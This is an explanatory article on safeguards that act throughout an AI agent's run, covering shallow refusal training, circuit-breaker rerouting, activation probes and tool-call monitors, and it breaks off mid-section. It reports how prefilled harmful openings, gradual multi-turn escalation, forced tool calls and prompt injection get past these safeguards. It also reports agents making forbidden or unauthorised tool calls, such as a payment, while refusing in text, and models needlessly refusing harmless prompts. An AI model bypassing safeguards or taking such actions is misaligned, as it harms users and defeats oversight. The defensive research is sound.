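# Safeguards that act at every step of an AI agent's run: representation rerouting, probes, streaming classifiers and action monitors

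## Why an opening refusal does not protect a whole agent run

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually train them to refuse harmful requests. When the training works, the model declines in its first few words, for example with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This opening refusal is mostly enough for a chatbot, which answers and then stops. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to work through a task in a loop, calling software tools and reading what they return. It may write thousands of words and make dozens of tool calls after the point at which it would have refused. Some safeguards stay active throughout the run. Developers can retrain a model so that its harmful internal states break down, attach a small classifier that reads those states, score the text while the model is still writing it, or check every tool call before it runs.

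### How a model writes, and what refusal training changes

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. To write, it takes the request and everything written so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. If x stands for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the response, the probability of a whole response is a product of these single predictions:

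P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens the model has already written, so a response tends to continue the way it started.

A model has dozens of layers between its input and its output probabilities, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, or internal representations, and they carry information that the written text may not show. A common way to extract this information is to average the activations over many harmful requests, then subtract the average over many harmless ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new request's position along it gives a score. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses such a "refusal direction" to find which parts of an agent's input weaken its refusals.

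Refusal training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on harmful requests paired with written refusals to make those refusals likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward signal favours the safe ones. Neither method specifies how far into a response the training should keep the model safe.

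In practice, safety training mainly changed how responses began. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When the researchers started each of the base model's responses with a short refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could therefore already complete a refusal, and safety training only needed to supply the beginning. A token-by-token comparison of the two versions on harmful answers supported this, as their predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a response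 had begun harmfully, the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

The product above shows why ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves every later factor at one. The product is then zero, so the harmful answer never appears in a test, but the model would still complete it if given the first token.

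Qi and colleagues blamed the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin with part of a harmful answer and then break off, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalize. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, added an explanation based on the learning process. After the words "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal with some confidence, so training mainly changes its predictions for the opening tokens. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions at later positions, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off nearer one half, which supports a weaker version of the claim. They also found that a response can turn harmful even after a long stretch of proper refusal, so longer refusals do not fully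 solve the problem.

Better training does extend the effect further into the response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42–57% to under 5%, and the model lost about two points on a test of general helpfulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation before it commits to a reply, and the effect of training spreads over that assessment instead of concentrating on the first few tokens.

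These gains come with more needless refusals, at least with the methods that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares. After preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse responses), the model Gemma-2-9B produced harmful output in only 3.4% of adversarial attempts, but it refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that looked risky. When trained on written safety reasoning instead, it refused only 0.8% of those harmless prompts, but 38.6% of the attacks succeeded.

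The shallow pattern is well known, but it is less certain how widely it holds. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with the idea "in selected models and settings", and most of the measurements above come from open models with seven to nine billion parameters. This uncertainty matters less for agents, because even safety that holds for the first hundred tokens of a response covers only a small part of a run that lasts tens of thousands of tokens.

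### What changes when the model is an agent

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a file path or a web address. Software outside the model carries out the call and returns the result as text. An action and its result make one step. The full record of a run, including the request, reasoning, calls and results, is its trajectory. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) writes the action at step t as aₜ and the result as oₜ. Before action aₜ, the agent has the user's request and the history (a₀, o₀), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), in which every result came from outside the model.

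This outside text is one reason an opening refusal may not protect the later steps. The model first judged the request, but by step 30 the request is a small part of what it is reading. A web page or file may contain a prompt injection, which is a hidden instruction meant to redirect the agent. The amount of text can matter too. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes runs of hundreds of steps in which a safety constraint appears near the start of the conversation, and the conversation has grown to tens of thousands of tokens by the time the robot arm nears the obstacle.

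*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length by adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful agent tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the paper's abstract reports a drop to 10% and its results section reports a drop to half the starting level. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Filler only roughly resembles real tool results, and some of the extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution, since performance on harmless tasks also dropped. Still, for two of the four models, the refusal rate on short prompts was a poor predictor of the rate on long ones.

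Harm can also arise late, from a request that gave no reason to refuse. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. No single message in the trajectory reads as harmful. Refusing at the start would have been a mistake, because the task was legitimate until the payment. Even when a request is harmful from the start, the refusal may come too late. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun to act.

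Harmful tool calls also look nothing like the harmful prose that most refusal training concentrates on. A call that exports patient records, for example, is a tool name and a few arguments. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in scenarios from fields such as pharmacy and finance. Every model sometimes attempted a forbidden call even though it refused in its closing message. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before any call.

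Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took requests that a model had refused in chat and posed them again with tools available. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of these requests then led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest rate is less reassuring than it looks because that model, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The second version of each request also named the tool to use, so the availability of tools was not the only change.

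*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the instructions and tools around it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in plain conversation, 55.1% when it was shown tools but told to answer in prose, and 9.6% when it was told to act through the tools. All eight models refused less in the last condition, though Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell only from 93.5% to 78.0%.

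Refusal training in plain text can carry over in part to an agent's tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned small open models to refuse harmful requests in words, with no tools involved. In three of the combinations of model and training recipe, the models afterwards made fewer harmful tool calls and kept using the tool for harmless requests. Before that training, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls across seven models, so a refusal in the text was weak evidence that the model had held back the call. Holding back the call did not guarantee safety either. Mistral-7B seldom used the tool on harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call.

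### A five-step run in a code repository

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a code repository. At step 1 the agent reads the files. At step 2 it edits several of them, and at step 3 it runs the tests, one of which fails with an error that mentions a settings file. At step 4 it opens that file, which holds the project's passwords. At step 5 it proposes to upload the file to a public site. The agent might be following an instruction hidden in one of the files it read at step 1, or clumsily trying to share the failing test with someone who could help. In both cases the user's request was harmless, so the agent had no reason to refuse it at the start.

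| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Inside the model's weights, at every token of all five steps; at step 5 it could garble the upload call while the model writes it | The model's activations, so far as they resemble the harmful examples used in training |
| Probe | Beside the model, on the activations for any token; its score could rise at step 5 before the call is complete | The model's activations, which reflect the request and all the tool results so far |
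| Streaming classifier | On the text as the model writes it, including the wording of the upload call | The words written so far; an exchange classifier also has the user's input |
| Action monitor | Between the finished call and its execution, at each of the five steps | The tool's name and arguments and, in many designs, the request and earlier steps |

The upload call may be a single line with a file name and an address. A streaming classifier given only this line could easily pass it, while an action monitor with a rule against sending password files off the machine can catch it from that line alone. Rerouting and probes depend on whether the model's activations reflect that something is wrong, and some research suggests they may. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed rerouting to act on harmful internal states after a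 model has got past its refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in the activations became easier to detect as a harmful response grew longer, and Rodríguez and colleagues could still read the harmfulness of a request from the activations when tools had lowered the refusal rate. These findings all concern content that is harmful on its face, and an upload that is wrong only because of the file's contents and destination is harder to detect.

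### False alarms, misses and thresholds

Any safeguard that sorts steps into safe and unsafe can err in two ways. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Mou and colleagues tested several guard models on 1,220 agent steps from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection; 868 of the steps were safe and 352 unsafe. Their published accuracy figures imply these counts:

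| Guard model | Unsafe steps flagged | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps flagged | Safe steps passed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 352 | 0 | 540 | 328 | 0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 6 | 346 | 13 | 855 | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| TS-Guard | 315 | 37 | 64 | 804 | 10.5% | 7.4% |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged every unsafe step but also most of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, built to moderate ordinary text, raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the unsafe steps. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained for tool calls, missed more unsafe steps than GPT-4o and raised more false alarms than Qwen3Guard. It was the only one of the three to keep both error rates near or below 10%, though on a benchmark its own developers built.

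Many safeguards return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the safeguard steps in. A lower threshold catches more harmful steps but also flags more harmless ones. A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable for a single step can be troublesome over a run. If TS-Guard's false alarms occurred independently at 7.4% per step, about 78% of harmless 20-step runs would trigger at least one. Unsafe steps make up 29% of this test set but are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use. If only ten of 10,000 steps were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about nine correct alarms and 740 false ones.

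## Representation rerouting, which makes harmful internal states break down

Refusal training changes how a model begins an answer but mostly leaves intact its ability to finish a harmful one. In 2024 Zou and colleagues tried to remove that ability. They used a training method called representation rerouting (RR) to build a "circuit breaker" into the model's weights, which interrupts the model when its activations match those that produce harmful output. The trained model needs no extra safeguard running beside it. It behaves much as before on ordinary text, but on harmful text its activations shift to a useless state and its output becomes incoherent.

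The argument for training on activations is that harmful answers are fewer and more predictable than the requests that can elicit them. An attacker can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, and a defence trained against known phrasings may miss a new one. If training breaks the internal states that produce harmful answers, it should no longer matter how the request was made. The attacker also has to keep the model producing harmful output for the whole response, so a safeguard that acts at every token has many chances to interrupt. This reasoning assumes that a harmful answer goes with much the same activations whatever came before it, and later work on long conversations gives reason to doubt that.

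### Two models, two sets of examples and two losses

Zou and colleagues start with a finished model and a copy of it. They freeze the original and use it only to supply reference activations. To the copy they add low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights, and they train only these adapters. A layer with weight matrix W then computes with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The researchers preferred adapters to changing the weights directly because training was more stable and the model kept more of its abilities.

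The examples come in two sets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text on a wide range of topics, written by an uncensored language model. The researchers removed any text that overlapped closely with their later test questions. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary instructional conversations, harmless prompts that look risky and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, proper refusals.

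At each step the training software draws a batch from each set, runs both models on it and compares their activations. For a harmful example, let a be the original model's activation at some token and b the copy's activation at the same token. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training lowers the loss by turning the copy's activations away from the original's until the two are at right angles.

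Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers. If the original activation is (3, 4) and the copy's is (4, 3), both have length 5. Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The copy is still close to its old harmful state, and the loss is high. If training moves the copy's activation to (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0 and the loss is zero.

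| Copy's activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (0, 5) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows why the loss includes a ReLU, which stops training from pushing the new state past a right angle to the original and towards its exact opposite. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers instead of two, so a vast number of directions are at right angles to any given one. The loss is the same for all of them, which probably helps to explain why a broken response can be gibberish rather than a clear refusal.

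For an example from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖a − b‖

This distance is about 1.41 between (3, 4) and (4, 3). The retain loss is stricter than the rerouting loss because it requires harmless activations to keep both their length and their direction, while the rerouting loss only requires harmful activations to change direction. For example, (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), so their cosine is 1, but the distance between them is 5.

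The training combines the two losses with weights that change as it goes on:

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weight on breaking harmful states therefore falls from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss, which protects ordinary states, rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain loss's weight can start at 0 because the copy has hardly changed yet. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, with 16 examples in each batch.

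Zou and colleagues tried other targets for the harmful activations. One was a single fixed random vector, which an earlier method for removing knowledge from models uses. On Llama-3-8B, training with this target failed to converge. Training with a new random vector at every step did converge, but the average attack success rate was 9.7%, against 2.5% with the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, the fixed vector gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but the model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability with a maximum of 10 (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss was therefore the better compromise in these tests, though not always the strongest defence. The researchers left for future work the idea of steering harmful states towards a refusal or towards the token that ends a text, either of which might produce a cleaner stop.

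### Harmful answers without their requests

Most models that developers want to protect already refuse harmful requests, which complicates building the circuit breaker set. If an example pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, the request alone can put the model into the states that lead to a refusal. Training on that example could then damage the refusal and teach the model little about the states that arise after a refusal has failed. Zou and colleagues therefore removed harmful requests from examples in the set and kept the harmful answers. Without a request to refuse, the model processes the answer much as it would if its refusal had already been bypassed. The retain set includes proper refusals, which preserve the model's ability to refuse while the new training adds a safeguard for when refusal fails.

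On Llama-3-8B, adding examples that bypass the refusal lowered the average attack success rate over six test conditions from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also weakened the model's general abilities.

Leaving out the request also suits agents. In the repository run described earlier, the user asked for nothing harmful, so a safeguard that only harmful requests could trigger would not have activated. But in an agent's run, thousands of words of harmless material may come before the harmful output. Training on harmful answers with nothing before them gives the copy little practice with this.

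### What the change looks like from inside

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and placed adapters in every layer up to layer 20. They ran the original and the rerouted Llama-3-8B on the same harmful text and compared activations layer by layer. At layer 5 the activations still matched, but from layer 10 on, the cosine similarity between them dropped sharply. The drop occurred while the model was still reading a harmful opening supplied by the researchers, before it had generated any tokens. The activation vectors often grew much longer too, although the rerouting loss doesn't depend on their length.

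The break sometimes comes later. In one example with Mistral-7B, the activations changed only after the model had begun to write. The researchers say that a model under attack commonly starts writing harmful content, then switches to meaningless text before it produces anything useful.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) put five harmful requests directly to the rerouted Llama model. It refused four in the ordinary way and answered the fifth with a few words of broken English, then stray symbols, then the same fragment over and over. A chatbot's user can ignore such a response, but the software around an agent has to handle it. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects the breakdown, stops the model and replaces the garbled text with a plain message.

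### The 2024 results on single requests

The main test used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks for measuring how often models comply. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B under ten conditions, one with the plain requests and nine with different attacks. An automatic classifier labeled the responses, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. None of the attacks had appeared in the training data.

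| Measure | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Harmful compliance, response already begun harmfully | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Average over all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
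| Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

The second row is most relevant to the weakness of opening refusals. Once a response had begun harmfully, the original Llama model completed it about five times in six, and the rerouted one about once in thirty. Compliance was higher than average under the attack that worked best on each rerouted model, at 9.6% for Llama and 23.3% for Mistral.

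The researchers compared the rerouted model with R2D2, a variant of Mistral-7B trained against one particular attack. R2D2 resisted that attack slightly better, but its average over the ten conditions was 31.7% and its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. This supports the argument for targeting answers instead of attacks. Another Llama model, Cygnet, averaged 0.8% and scored higher than the original on general tests. Cygnet combines rerouting with other methods of controlling activations, so its result doesn't show what rerouting can do alone.

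Protection varied across kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. On Llama-3-8B, protection was strong within the training category and weaker on less similar categories. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral-7B was less sensitive to the choice of training category. Developers still have to anticipate most kinds of harmful answer, even though there may be fewer of these than kinds of request.

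The method also worked on a model that reads images, which matters for agents that look at screenshots. The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B on 133 harmful requests that combined text with a picture altered to mislead the model. It complied with 91.0% of them before rerouting and 14.3% after. With an instruction to avoid harmful responses instead of rerouting, it complied with 96.2%.

These figures come from tests in 2024 on models with seven or eight billion parameters. The method's inventors ran the tests themselves and chose their training settings using validation examples from the same benchmark. They limited their conclusions to single-turn conversations, meaning one request and one answer.

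### One harmful tool call at a time

Zou and colleagues also built a test for agents from 100 requests for harmful actions in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each request comes with the definition of a function that would carry it out, such as one that sends an email. In the direct condition, the model can call the function or decline. In the forced condition, its response must begin with the function's name, so it can't open with a refusal. Major providers offer this setting to developers for legitimate purposes.

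The researchers added tool calls to both training sets. They took function definitions from a public dataset, had a language model write harmful requests involving those functions, and recorded the calls GPT-3.5-turbo made in response. They put the harmless calls from the same dataset in the retain set. GPT-4-turbo judged whether each test response complied with the request.

| Llama-3-8B | Harmful calls, direct | Harmful calls, forced | Score on an ordinary function-calling test |
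|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 74.8 |
| Original with a safety instruction | 29 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 72.0 |
| Rerouted | 8 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 76.0 |

Zou and colleagues report reductions of 84% and 83%, but the counts in their results give 86% and 83%. The safety instruction halved the harmful calls when the model was free to decline, but had almost no effect when the call was forced. Rerouting worked nearly as well in the forced condition as in the direct one, as expected of a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's first words.

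The test covers only single calls, not long runs. The agent reads one request and one function definition, makes at most one call, and never sees a result. It also reads no text from web pages or files before making the call. At a rate of 14 harmful calls out of 100, an agent that made many attempts would make many harmful calls.

Another limit is that the loss needs harmful examples whose activations differ from those of harmless ones. Zou and colleagues describe their target as content that a model should never produce, but few tool calls fit that description. The invoice payment described earlier would have read the same if the user had authorised it. If the unauthorised version is in the circuit breaker set and the authorised version is in the retain set, the two losses conflict unless the model's activations already reflect whether the user authorised the payment. The fraud and harassment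 requests in the test were recognisably harmful from their wording alone, so the good results are little evidence of how the method handles calls that are wrong only in context.

### Conversations that turn harmful slowly

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the rerouted Llama-3-8B with conversations that escalate gradually towards a harmful aim. They ran 20 automated attempts for each of ten aims, with at most ten turns per conversation. The attempts succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% of the time against the rerouted model. Rerouting therefore reduced the success rate by less than a sixth, compared with about nine tenths in the 2024 tests of single requests.

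The exact figure may be unreliable. The success rate against the rerouted model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the aim, and for one aim it was higher than against the original model. Many of the percentages are not multiples of 5, as they would be with 20 attempts each, so some attempts seem to be missing from the count. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the language models they used as judges did not always agree with them about what counted as a successful attack. For their closer analysis, they produced five successful conversations by hand and checked each one.

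In that analysis, the researchers examined how the model represents a harmful answer at the end of a long conversation. They trained a probe on the activations for single-turn examples from Zou and colleagues' two sets. On held-out examples of the same kind, it classified more than 99% of tokens correctly. They then took the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations and ran it unchanged through the model repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding conversation before it.

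As the history grew, the probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn. With the full conversation included, the activations lay closer to the retain set than to the circuit breaker set. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the harmful aim, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again. The same happened in the original Llama model, so rerouting had not caused the effect.

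This would explain the weak result. Rerouting trains the copy to break down in the region of activation space where blunt harmful answers lie. A long and apparently harmless history moves the same answer out of that region, so the copy doesn't break down. In the two-number example, the training rerouted harmful text whose original activation is (3, 4). If the history shifts that activation to where retain examples lie, the retain loss has trained the copy to keep it unchanged.

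*Any-Depth Alignment* found that signs of harm became easier to detect as a harmful response grew longer. This seems to conflict with the result above, which came from lengthening the material before the response instead. An agent's run lengthens both, and it's unclear from these measurements which effect would be stronger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their account as a possible explanation, and the evidence for it is limited. They tested only five conversations, all from one family of attack, and a probe trained on single exchanges may react to a conversation's unfamiliar length and form instead of its harmfulness. One of their checks is relevant to agents. When they put the whole history into a single user message, the probe's readings hardly changed, so the effect came from the content and not from its division into turns. Tool results also accumulate before an agent's next action,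 so a run full of harmless files and web pages could plausibly have a similar effect, though the study didn't test this.

### Adding longer conversations to the training

If the rerouted region is too small, the natural remedy is to add examples from outside it. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used multi-turn attacks on another model to obtain harmful answers. They added each answer to the circuit breaker set, paired with a single-turn version of its request, and tested the result against three families of multi-turn attack. The first family in the table below supplied the new training examples. The last column averages four tests made up of harmless prompts, many of which look risky.

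| Llama-3-8B | Attack success, first family | Second family | Third family | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Rerouted on single-turn data | 36.5% | 5.0% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| With answers from multi-turn attacks added | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| With harmless answers on sensitive topics also added | 15.0% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 19.8% |
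| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

The added answers helped against all three families, including the two that had supplied no training data. The third is the family that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. Its attacks succeeded only 18.0% of the time here against the model rerouted on single-turn data alone, compared with 54.2% in their study. The two studies used different harmful aims, attack software and judges, so neither number is a fixed property of the method. In both studies, though, single-turn training left a sizeable gap.

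But the resulting model also refused more than a third of harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundary that rerouting creates. For example, questions about the health effects of a drug produce activations close to those of harmful text about the same drug. When the circuit breaker set grows, the training disrupts these nearby harmless activations too.

Their method, X-Boundary, deals with the neighbours in two ways. It adds harmless answers on sensitive topics to the retain set, which holds their activations in place. It also adds a third loss to the two that Zou and colleagues used:

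L_separate = ReLU(cos(r, s))

Here r is the copy's activation for a refusal of a harmful request, and s is the original model's activation for a harmless answer on a sensitive topic. The formula uses refusals because the first two losses bring most harmful activations close to those of refusals, so pushing refusals away from the harmless answers also moves the harmful activations away.

On Llama-3-8B, this reduced needless refusals to 14.8% with almost no loss of protection. The gain was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, the biggest model in the study. It refused 47.8% of the harmless prompts on average after plain rerouting with the added attack data, but only 7.8% after X-Boundary, and attack success rates under the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. Scores in mathematics and coding barely changed. The harmless training prompts came from the same source as one of the four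 refusal tests, so the result on that test probably overstates the improvement. But the separation loss also reduced refusals on the tests from other sources, which makes the improvement more credible.

Lu and colleagues also used the new multi-turn data for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to refuse. On Llama-3-8B, this gave attack success rates of 19.5%, 0.5% and 8.0%, almost the same as with rerouting, so most of the protection may have come from the data. The choice of method clearly mattered on Mistral-7B, where the rates were 37.5%, 22.0% and 18.0% with fine-tuning but 15.0%, 11.5% and 12.0% with rerouting.

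*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) generalizes this idea with a triplet loss, a standard machine learning tool that compares three examples at a time, pulling two of the same kind together and pushing the third away. Rerouting only moves harmful activations away from their original positions, whereas a triplet loss also controls where they lie relative to harmless ones. The paper reports better resistance to attacks on both the input text and the model's internal representation of it, without a loss of general ability.

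Later training has narrowed the gap for conversations but not closed it. About one in six attempts still succeeded against the X-Boundary version of Llama-3-8B in the family of attacks that supplied its training data. Lu and colleagues measured conversations, not tool calls, so an agent's developer would still have to collect harmful trajectories and test whether the same remedy works on them.

### Models that reason before they answer

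Many agents run on reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate thoughts before an answer or a tool call. Plain rerouting did badly on the small reasoning models that two teams tested. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied it to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained on 3,724 harmful examples that included both reasoning and answers. The average success rate of five attacks was 52.6% without rerouting and rose to 62.1% with it.

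With rerouting, the harmfulness score on plain harmful requests fell from 37.3 to 1.7 on one test but rose from 36.2 to 62.2 on another. The tests use different automatic judges, and the first test's judge counts a response as harmful only to the extent that it is specific and convincing. Some of the difference may come from how each judge scores broken text, but Jeung and colleagues do not settle this. They also kept the training settings that Zou and colleagues had chosen for ordinary models, and they tested rerouting as a competitor to their own method.

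Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the same model. Rerouting lowered attack success only from 55.4% to 52.8% on single requests, and from 83.5% to 77.5% in the first family of conversations. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may arrange their activations differently. X-Boundary lowered the two rates to 13.3% and 34.0%. It uses the same rerouting loss, so that loss can evidently work on a reasoning model when combined with suitable data and other losses. The X-Boundary model kept its accuracy on a hard mathematics test while writing about 15% less, but Lu and colleagues warn that shorter reasoning may have drawbacks that the test did not show.

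Other researchers have returned to training how the response starts. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that writing out the reasoning suppresses a model's ability to detect risk. Its method trains the model to represent the risk in its activations before the reasoning begins. Jeung and colleagues' own method trains the model to open its reasoning on harmful requests with a fixed eight-token reminder to think about safety. It cut the average success rate of the five attacks to 8.8%.

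The model also wrote the reminder later in its reasoning, where it hadn't been trained to. It wrote the reminder about 0.2 times per mathematics problem, 1.7 times per plain harmful request and more than eight times per request under one of the stronger attacks. That attack still succeeded in 26.3% of cases despite the repeated reminders.

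## Probes that read the model's internal state as it writes

A probe is a small classifier that computes a harm score from the activations the model produces anyway. The software around the model can then stop the response or send it for a closer check. The probe leaves the model unchanged, and the operator can move the score threshold at any time. Representation rerouting is built into the model's weights, so a developer who wants to adjust it has to train the model again.

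### From activations to a harm score

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If hₜ is the activation at token t, w the list of weights and b the constant, then

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The first line gives a raw score, and the second converts it into a probability of harm. For example, with an activation of (3, 4), weights of (2, −1) and a constant of 1, the score is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which becomes a probability of 0.95. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. To read several layers at once, the probe joins their activations into one list and learns a weight for every entry.

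A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the internal state it reads. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that they describe as having 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter, so even the small Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

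### Training a probe to judge unfinished responses

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a probe that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a model's responses. The probe has to give a score after every token, while the model is still writing. This is difficult because each label in the training data describes a whole exchange between a user and the model.

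Ordinary training would apply the exchange's label at every position. If pₜ is the probe's estimate at position t of the probability that the exchange is harmful, the loss there is −ln(pₜ) for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening, and only one later turns harmful. At each position in the opening, the two losses add up to −ln(pₜ) − ln(1 − pₜ), which is lowest at pₜ = 0.5, so the probe would learn to output 0.5 for text in which nothing harmful has happened yet. This is a serious fault in a streaming safeguard, because a single reading above the threshold cuts off the rest of the response.

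Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens before converting them into a probability:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A window of four tokens shows the effect:

| Scores in the window | Average | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 5, −3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.95 |

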